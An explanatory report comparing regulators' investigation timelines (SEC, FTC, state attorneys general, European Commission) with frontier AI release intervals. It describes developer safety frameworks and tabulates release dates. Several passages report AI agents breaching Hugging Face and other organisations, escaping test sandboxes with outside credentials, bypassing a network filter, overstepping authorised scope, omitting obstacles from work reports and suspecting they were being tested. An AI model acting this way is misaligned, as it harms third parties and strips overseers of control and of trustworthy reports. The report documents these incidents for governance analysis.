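# How long regulators take to investigate AI developers, compared with how often frontier models are released

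## What has to happen between an insider's warning and a changed release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available when its developer releases it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models, and the leading developers now release a new one every few weeks or months. But a government investigation of a company often takes a year or more. An insider warning is a report by a current or former employee, contractor or adviser that a developer's model or practice is dangerous or unlawful. Insiders can see a problem before the public does, but if they report it to a government authority, the warning's effect on the next release depends partly on how quickly officials can work.

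Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable", and California's is based on computing power. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to TensorFeed, with the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The bill's sponsors first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it to meet objections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

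### How a model reaches the public, and who decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's release into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it, often through a limited preview for selected customers or testers before general public access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

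Alongside these steps, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling the most dangerous capabilities, requires automated tests of every covered model before deployment. The tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the results leave doubt, the company can order slower work: attempts by human experts to draw the ability out, laboratory studies, or assessment by outside specialists.

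A model can cause harm well before its public release. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A warning about this kind of hazard has to arrive before staff first run the model with the relevant tools, and one that arrives just before the public launch is too late.

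The developer decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends a course. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without them; OpenAI notes that the group cannot "filibuster". A safety committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting these rules, Axios reported, although the company's November account still gives the advisory group and the board committee these roles.

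Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company called a voluntary framework when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier versions left deployment decisions to the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, the power to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). That amendment added no power to stop a release.

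SB 53 leaves the choice with the developer too. According to its text, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed federal rules that would bring in outsiders. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails testing, while OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Without a rule like Anthropic's, a US authority that wants a release changed has to persuade the developer or obtain an order under a law it already enforces.

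### Four authorities that might receive the warning

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the federal securities laws, which forbid both listed and private companies to mislead the people who buy their shares. An insider might take a safety warning to the SEC if a developer told investors something about its models or testing that the insider knows to be false.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. An insider might warn it that a developer advertised safeguards it never built, or sold a product likely to injure consumers in ways they could not reasonably avoid.

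State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, enforce state consumer-protection laws, and California's also enforces SB 53. An insider might warn one of them that a developer has misled or endangered the state's residents or, in California, has broken its published safety framework.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. An insider might warn the Commission that the provider of one of the most capable models has failed to assess or reduce what the Act calls systemic risk.

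### Five steps from warning to act

Whichever authority it goes to, a warning has to pass through five steps: receipt, sorting, gathering evidence, decision and act.

The authority's clock starts at receipt, when the warning arrives by web form, letter, telephone or lawyer. Many insiders will have gone to their employer first. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the company's safety rules, and in early 2026 Anthropic widened its internal reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Time spent on an internal report leaves an outside authority less time to act. But the internal route can also be the quickest. OpenAI has a fast track for severe risks that develop suddenly, in which its advisory group handles the report urgently and the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

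Officials then sort the warning by asking whether it falls under their law, whether the source is credible, and how serious the danger is, which can depend on whose definition they use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its Californian and European duties, defines systemic risk to include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The company's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold for "severe harm", at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An insider's warning can therefore matter under the law even when the danger falls below the company's own threshold for severe harm.

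To gather evidence, officials often send the company a civil investigative demand or a subpoena, both of which are compulsory requests for documents or testimony. Much of what they would want is already in writing. OpenAI compiles separate reports on each covered model's capabilities and safeguards, and records the advisory group's decision and reasoning. According to its governance framework, it also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that justification might fail. An insider who can name these documents helps officials work out what to request. Staff outside the safety teams may also be able to name them, because employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Some outsiders may be able to as well, because OpenAI has agreed to give four assessment organisations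 access to its internal systems and, for at least one of them, to selected unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

When a developer is accused of breaking a promise, officials must also establish which version of the promise was in force at the time. Developers revise these promises often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version since late February.

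Then an authority such as a panel of commissioners, an attorney general or a judge decides whether to drop the matter, seek a promise from the company or impose a requirement or penalty. The evidence will seldom make this decision easy. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it uses judgment across all the evidence, as well as test scores, to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Outside officials, with less time and fewer specialists, are unlikely to find the same results clearer.

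The authority then acts against the company, for example with a letter, an order, a lawsuit or a settlement. The steps in this process can overlap. Officials may write to a developer while they are still sorting warnings, and some can ask for an interim measure, a temporary order that takes effect before the investigation reaches a finding.

### Which clock to read

Processing time is the number of days from when an authority receives a warning to a particular step, so the figure means little unless the step is specified. Three steps recur below. First contact is the authority's first formal question or demand to the company. A binding act is an order, injunction or measure that the company must obey. The final outcome is the end of the case, by judgment, settlement or closure.

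On the developer's side the matching quantity is the pre-release window: the days between the moment evidence of a problem exists inside the developer and the model's public release. Let W be that window, D the days the insider takes before reporting, and P the authority's processing time to the step in question. The authority reaches that step before the release only if

D + P < W.

The developer has a good deal of control over W because it picks the release date and decides how early to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Evidence would then exist earlier, and W would grow even if release dates stayed the same.

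A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of step matters. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 12 April 2027 and gets a bad test result six weeks earlier.

| Date | Event | Days since receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | A test shows that the unreleased model gives novices real help with a dangerous pathogen | – |
| 15 March | An engineer reports the result to an authority | 0 |
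| 5 April | The authority sends the company its first questions (first contact) | 21 |
| 12 April | The company releases the model | 28 |
| 14 June | A court orders the company to restrict access (binding act) | 91 |
| 12 July | The company releases its next model | 119 |
| 14 March 2028 | The parties settle (final outcome) | 365 |

The window before release was 42 days. The engineer used 14 of them to check the result and find a lawyer, which left the authority 28. The authority first contacted the company 21 days after receiving the warning, a week before the release date, but its binding act came nine weeks after that date. Its questions of 5 April required the company to answer but did not stop it from launching. A cautious management might have postponed the launch on receiving them, and another might have gone ahead, so first contact before a release creates an opportunity to change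 it but does not guarantee a change.

### A warning about one model, and a warning about a practice

The engineer in the example warned that one model, with a particular ability, should not be released as planned. Such a warning loses most of its value at release, because people who might misuse the model then have access to it and the company has customers who depend on it. The record may also become outdated quickly. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and treats an update as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

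A practice warning concerns something the developer does repeatedly, such as rushing its tests. In a variant of the invented case, the engineer reports a decision to cut testing from six weeks to one for all models. The order of 14 June would then require the company to restore the six weeks. If every date in the table stays the same, the order still comes too late for the April model, but it comes 28 days before the July one and would apply to every model after that.

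SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and staff who report a violation of the Act, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. These categories only loosely match the two kinds of complaint, since a violation can be a single missing report. Real complaints about practices tend to be broader than the invented example. ITPro reported in November 2026 that California's suit against OpenAI alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

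Practice warnings lengthen the third step, because officials must collect evidence from several models to show a pattern. The practice may also be hard to judge from outside. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its own deadline and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and said it was now tracking the gaps in technique. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that haste produced worse tests. An insider could have reported the episode as slack compliance, while the company presented it as learning from experience, and an authority would have had to decide which account was right.

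### What can change

A developer can change a release in five ways. It can cancel the model, delay it, narrow access to it, add safeguards, or withdraw it after release. In 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company designated as "Critical" in cybersecurity ability.

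Cancellation is probably the least likely result of a successful warning. OpenAI asks its advisory group to recommend actions that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, and the group can suggest alternative deployment conditions or more effective safeguards. Narrower access, such as a preview for vetted users only, lets a company keep most of its launch. An authority that asks only for a change like this may also get agreement sooner than one that asks the company not to release the model.

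A developer can withdraw a model only while it runs the model on machines it controls. Publishing the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, matters more to an insider worried about misuse, because anyone can then copy and run them and nobody can recall them. A developer may offer a model as an online service for months before publishing its weights. OpenAI's rules count the release of weights as a significant change that can call for a fresh assessment, so a model can in effect have two release dates.

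## How often frontier models are released, and how much time precedes a release

The table below lists the frontier releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from August 2025 to November 2026. It also gives the release interval, which is the number of days since the same developer's previous frontier release. A model's release date is the day its developer began a rollout that was meant to reach the public. The table therefore leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about forty vetted partners on 7 April 2026, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*. It also leaves out the smaller, cheaper models that developers sell alongside their best ones.

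| Developer | Model | Release date | Interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
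| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 54 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 |
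| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | – |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 223 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 41 |

The median interval between releases is 56 days for OpenAI, 54 for Anthropic and 93 for Google, though Google's figure means little because it comes from only three intervals. The median of all twenty intervals is about 56 days. The table has 23 releases in 469 days, so an authority that watches all three companies sees a new frontier model about every three weeks.

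Some dates are more certain than others. OpenAI publishes a list with the dates of its releases since July 2026. The date for Carbon comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a web roundup, which also places Argon in October. The table instead uses 30 September for Argon, the day Google announced it with restricted access. The date for Fable 5 comes from its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The date for Opus 5 is the day the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, published the model's scores.

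The medians also depend on what counts as a frontier release. The table includes GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in programming, because OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity ability. Without it, OpenAI's median rises to 75 days. The table includes both of Anthropic's top lines, Opus and Fable, because Opus 5.5 scored slightly above Fable 5.1 on a widely used index of ability. It omits Claude Opus 4.8, which, judging by its number, came out between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Including it would lower Anthropic's median to between 46 and 51 days, depending on its release date.

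The intervals are much shorter when the cheaper models are included. After Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September (19 days later), GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September (7 days), GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October (27 days) and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (22 days). OpenAI advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and professional work, so an authority worried about what a model can do would find it hard to ignore.

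Developers can release models this often partly because they don't train each one from scratch. AI Central reported that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model since GPT-4.5 with a newly trained base. For the versions in between, OpenAI had further trained the same base. A dangerous ability that comes from the base can carry over from one release to the next, so a warning about one model may still be useful for its successor.

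### How long a model stays in the lead

The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single Capabilities Index. In July 2026 its researcher Jaeho Lee published an analysis of how long each model had held the top score. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

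The lead has changed again since then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score in late October 2026. Fable 5.2 then set a new record of 174 points, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra had come out 67 days before Fable 5.2, so it held or shared the top score for at most 67 days.

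These figures measure competition between developers, which the release interval doesn't capture. A company that holds a model back for seven weeks to answer an authority's questions may lose the lead, and its managers know this when they decide whether to wait. At the same rate, the leading model would be replaced about seven times during a year-long investigation.

### How long testers have had

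The time before a release is harder to measure than the time between releases, because it starts with an event inside the company. The best-known evidence is about testing time and comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI said that it spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the *Washington Post* that the company had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. In April 2025 Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months previously. Some testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that testers discovered some of its dangerous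 abilities only two months into the testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. An automated test can cover in hours what once took a team weeks, but this doesn't fully address the tester's remark about GPT-4, because people find some abilities only by trying things that nobody thought to automate. Both newspaper reports relied heavily on unnamed insiders and covered only one company.

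The *Post* published its insider account two months after GPT-4o came out. The *Financial Times* published its account on 11 April 2025, and o3 came out five days later, on 16 April, according to Epoch AI. Neither report stopped the model it covered.

Developers disclose more about who tested the models of late 2026 than about how long the testing took. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside testers that examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; METR, a non-profit evaluator; and Frontier Design. Anthropic also put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios,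 against 39% for Mythos 5. A company has results like these before the public does, and they are specific enough for an insider to report. They are not conclusive, though, because the new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Internal use gives another rough measure of the time before a release. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that during pre-release testing the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and designed three working electronic devices. Staff therefore probably had a usable model for weeks before 9 November. OpenAI also used the GPT-6.2 models internally before release, under controls similar to those for customers, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and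 Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' safety report.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company formalised the start of internal use by requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation first. This evaluation tests whether the model stays within its instructions and limits. Staff use was then restricted for a period before OpenAI made Astra more widely available to them as a coding agent. An insider worried about internal use therefore had two deadlines before the public release, the start of restricted use and the start of wider use.

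### The window for GPT-6 Astra

Astra has the best-documented window of any model in the table. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI said Astra met that threshold. The rollout began two days later, so the window was at least 27 days long.

OpenAI had internal evidence before the statement. On 20 July, it established that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it then tightened its controls on training and evaluation, and "soon after" determined that Astra might reach the Critical level. If that determination came after 20 July, as the order of events suggests, the window was 27 to 45 days.

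Even so, the time between Astra's first bad result and its launch is probably longer than usual. OpenAI had delayed the release because of the model's cyber ability, according to The Next Web (2026), and a model that raised no such alarm would launch sooner after its first bad result. OpenAI also announced the problem itself, so nobody needed an insider to learn of it.

The launch also took place in stages. A limited set of organisations had access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. On 7 October, 34 days after the first launch, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 was rolling out to ChatGPT users worldwide. The later dates may matter more than the first for a warning about misuse by the general public.

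The evidence kept changing after the launch. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a set of health evaluations because it had misconfigured the original tests. Until then, an official who relied on the launch-day document would have had the wrong figures.

### Outside evaluators who stay longer

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them for longer periods. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Fable 5.2 came out 25 days later. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

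OpenAI signed the agreements with its four assessment organisations on 16 November, the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.

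Four months is more than twice OpenAI's median interval between frontier releases. If the company keeps to its usual pace, it will release about two more frontier models before Apollo's team finishes in mid-March 2027. The assessment is therefore better suited to finding faults that persist across models than to informing a decision about one launch. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

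The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how a redaction affects its conclusions. An employee who talks to Apollo might still bring a problem to light, but OpenAI would have some control over what becomes public and when.

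### What made developers slow down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's first pauses followed the Hugging Face breach of 11–13 July, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. After OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it stopped the internal work with Astra that did not meet its new controls. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

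Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 the next day.

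By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a second, broader round of pauses that would suspend all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. Accounts of the trigger differ. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pauses to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked them to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

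Days later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision applied only to Astra, and the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model from the same generation, on 29 September, a day after the news broke.

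Outside authorities seem to have had little part in the year's interruptions. On 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) attributed the cancellation to safety concerns and mentioned no demand from the FTC. The inquiry had reportedly been under way for some weeks, so it may have influenced the company, but no public account says that it did. None of these accounts traces a pause to an insider who went to an authority, either. In each case the company was reacting to an incident or to its own tests. The exception is the government directive that led Anthropic to pull Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Gangwar (2026) mentions in passing in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding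 and robotics*.

### Whether releases have slowed

Xinhua noted that by October, executives of both companies had proposed coordinated slowdowns. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of one another.

OpenAI's latest interval, 75 days, is longer than its median of 56 but within its earlier range of 28 to 97 days. It exceeded the median because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. With an October release, the interval after GPT-6 Astra would have been 28 to 58 days, so the public waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new OpenAI flagship.

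Anthropic's releases show no sign of slowing. The company's three release intervals since July (39, 21 and 48 days) are all shorter than its median. Intervals within the Fable line also shortened, from 84 days between the first two models to 69 between the next two.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its new flagship, 50 days after the news that it had shelved the predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In that time, the company tested the new model and adjusted its refusals after finding that resistance to misuse had weakened. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's tests found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An authority that had begun investigating GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September would, by the time of the release, have been investigating a model that OpenAI no longer planned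 to sell.

The pauses may still delay later releases, because some of the models affected by a halt in training would not have been due until 2027.

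## The Securities and Exchange Commission: from tip to enforcement action

The SEC takes about two years on average from opening an investigation to bringing its first enforcement action. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about twelve frontier releases in that time. The SEC can act much faster in an emergency, usually to protect money or stop trading in a security. Its staff also review the documents of companies that plan to sell shares to the public. These now include Anthropic, which has filed for a public offering, and OpenAI, which has filed confidentially.

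### From the tip to the charges

Under the SEC's Enforcement Manual, revised in February 2026, staff check each tip for apparent reliability, detail and signs that someone broke securities law. They usually forward credible and substantive tips to investigators, who may open a matter under inquiry, a preliminary look at whether the case deserves a full investigation. The manual's guidelines for sorting public tips set no deadline.

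If the SEC is already examining the company, a credible tip generally goes to the staff on that matter, which saves the time needed to open a new one. If the tip falls under another agency's jurisdiction, SEC staff should refer it there. An engineer who reports a dangerous model without connecting it to something the company told investors might therefore wait for the SEC to sort the tip, then wait again at the next agency. Staff should consult the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower before sharing anything that could identify the source.

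Insiders who call the SEC's whistleblower hotline may also wait for a reply. The SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that the whistleblower office did not always answer voicemails promptly, as Sharek (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Rebecca L. Sharek*.

While a matter is informal, staff can ask a company for documents but can't compel it to hand them over. The law firm Whiteford's guide *The SEC Rewrote Its Enforcement Manual* (2026) gives this stage a general limit of sixty days, after which staff must close the matter or convert it into a formal investigation. Sixty days is already slightly longer than the median interval between frontier releases. Sharek's office found that regional offices differed significantly in how long they took over matters under inquiry.

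Staff need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas. The Director of Enforcement could approve one until March 2025, when the commissioners took that power back, so an order now needs a majority vote. To request an order, staff first send a memo to the Director's office, according to Mondaq's *SEC Overhauls Enforcement Manual*, and Whiteford describes several layers of internal review before the vote.

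OpenAI's history suggests how quickly the SEC could issue a subpoena under the old rule. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following February that the SEC had sent the company a subpoena in December, as part of an inquiry into whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The subpoena therefore came 14 to 44 days after the dismissal. That is shorter than the typical interval between model releases, but the dismissal was front-page news, so the SEC did not have to find it among thousands of tips.

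Gathering the evidence takes longer. In advice on whom companies should meet at the SEC, Whiteford's lawyers contrast senior officials with an investigator who has spent 18 months building the case. The 18 months is an illustration, but it fits the averages below. The law puts little pressure on investigators to match the pace of product launches, because the usual time limit for seeking civil penalties is five years. They can also ask a company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses that limit. Under the revised manual, an associate director or unit chief must approve the first 90 days of tolling, and the Director or a deputy must approve anything longer. Canellos, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Enforcement Division Revises Its Playbook*, think these approval rules could push staff to work faster.

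Before recommending charges, staff normally send the company a Wells notice, which describes the intended charges and gives the company a chance to argue against them. An associate director or unit chief must approve the notice, followed by the Director's office. The company has four weeks to reply by default, and senior officials should meet its lawyers within four weeks of receiving the reply. If both sides use all of this time, these steps take 56 days, equal to the median release interval. Staff may set a shorter period when timing is tight.

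Lawyers disagree about how much the new four-week default slows a case. Whiteford's guide describes it as double the old two-week baseline. Canellos and colleagues say companies already got at least four weeks in complex matters. They know the earlier practice well, since one of them, Gurbir Grewal, directed the division in 2023. They worry more about the Director's approval, which could cause a backlog if it comes to mean a detailed review of every case.

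A majority of commissioners must then vote to bring the case. If the company has agreed to settle, the settlement can become binding almost immediately after the vote. If the company contests the case in court, it doesn't have to change anything until a judge orders it to. The SEC can also leave an investigation open long after the Wells process without bringing a case.

### The agency's own averages

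For some years the SEC set itself targets for the average number of months from opening a matter to the first enforcement action, and for the share of first actions it filed within two years. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Average months from opening to first action | First actions filed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 21 | – |
| 2016 | 24.1 | 53% |
| 2017 | 24 | 52% |
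| 2018 | 25 | 49% |
| 2019 | about 24 | – |
| 2021 | 22.8 | 54% |

The SEC missed its targets by a wide margin. In fiscal 2017 its target was 20 months, according to Financial Advisor's *SEC Hiring Freeze Will Leave Just One Examiner Per 20 RIAs*. In fiscal 2018 the target was still 20 months, and the SEC aimed to bring 65% of first actions within two years, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019). In October 2018 the division stopped reporting on the two measures as agency-wide goals, although its managers kept tracking the pace of cases in regular reports and quarterly reviews.

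The newest figures in the table come from the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Enforcement Investigations* (Report 576, 2023). The average fell by 1.3 months between fiscal 2016 and 2021, or about 40 days, which is less than one release interval. The fiscal 2021 average was still more than 15 times the longest estimate of GPT-6 Astra's pre-release window, 45 days.

These averages probably understate how long an AI insider would wait. They are measured from when staff open a matter, so they exclude the time staff spend sorting the tip. They also combine simple cases with hard ones. In fiscal 2019, cases involving public companies averaged over 36 months, compared with about 24 for all cases. A dispute about what an AI developer told investors would be more like a public-company case than a small investment fraud case.

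The averages also cover only investigations that ended in an enforcement action. They leave out investigations that staff dropped and those that are still open, however long they have lasted. An insider who wants to know what will probably happen to a warning would need to know what share of tips lead to an investigation, what share of investigations lead to a case, and how long each step takes.

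The Inspector General's staff also surveyed the division for Report 576. About 87% of respondents agreed that managers stressed speed. But of about 320 staff below management level, roughly a fifth disagreed that managers did enough to spread efficient practices, use data analysis, or train people on tools that would speed up their work. Some respondents thought that better staffing, better systems and a simpler process for action memos, the documents in which staff recommend charges, might help. Others were concerned that the division was slow to close investigations after it became clear that no case would follow. This matters to an insider with a new tip because the staff who might take it up are still busy with earlier investigations.

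If an investigation of average length used the full sixty days at the informal stage and the full eight weeks of the Wells process, it would still take about 19 months for the formal order, the evidence and the votes even if the SEC abolished both periods.

### Fewer cases since 2025

The SEC has brought far fewer cases since the change of administration in 2025. Covington's *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (2026) counts 67 stand-alone actions in the first half of fiscal 2026, compared with 201 a year earlier. Stand-alone actions exclude routine cases, such as those that follow automatically from an earlier judgment. The 201 figure was unusually high because it included the last months of Gary Gensler's chairmanship, but 67 is also well below the 120 actions in the first half of fiscal 2022 and the 145 in the first half of fiscal 2018.

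Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) gives a similar count of 92 new actions in the same six months, though it probably includes more kinds of case. *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson, 2026) revised that to 93 and added an estimated 60 for April to June, for a total of 153 in nine months. The SEC brought 456 actions in the whole of fiscal 2025 and between 583 and 862 in each of the seven years before that. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 explains part of the drop, but the April to June figure, which the shutdown didn't affect, was still 58% below the average for that quarter since fiscal 2018. The drop for the full year may be less extreme, because September is usually the SEC's busiest month.

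A fall in the number of cases doesn't show that each one takes longer, since investigators with fewer cases might finish them sooner and a more selective agency might choose cases it can finish quickly. Insider trading, for example, rose from about 10% of actions in the first half to about 22% in the third quarter. If the SEC published a new average now, it could be shorter even if complicated disclosure cases took as long as before.

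Huffman and colleagues think that recent hiring may produce more investigations, with fewer of them leading to an enforcement action. An insider's warning would then be more likely to lead to first contact but less likely to lead to a binding act. The SEC's newest units are a working group on fraud against retail investors, formed in July 2026, and a unit for accounting and financial reporting, formed in August. It is unclear whether either would handle a warning that a developer had made false statements about its safety tests.

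### Whether a whistleblower speeds up a case

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) matches US government records of employees' allegations to federal enforcement actions against companies that had misstated their finances. Regulators began proceedings sooner in cases that involved a whistleblower than in cases that didn't. Whistleblower cases also ended in larger penalties for companies and employees, and longer prison sentences for executives.

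An insider's help plausibly saves time, but the study compared past cases and was not an experiment. Employees may be more likely to report the most blatant frauds, which regulators would have pursued quickly anyway. The sample also includes only cases in which regulators took action, so it can't show what happened to whistleblowers whose reports led to none. Financial misstatement is also the SEC's specialty. Its accountants can compare a ledger with a published account, while a claim that a model is safe enough to release rests on judgments that the developer's own staff may dispute.

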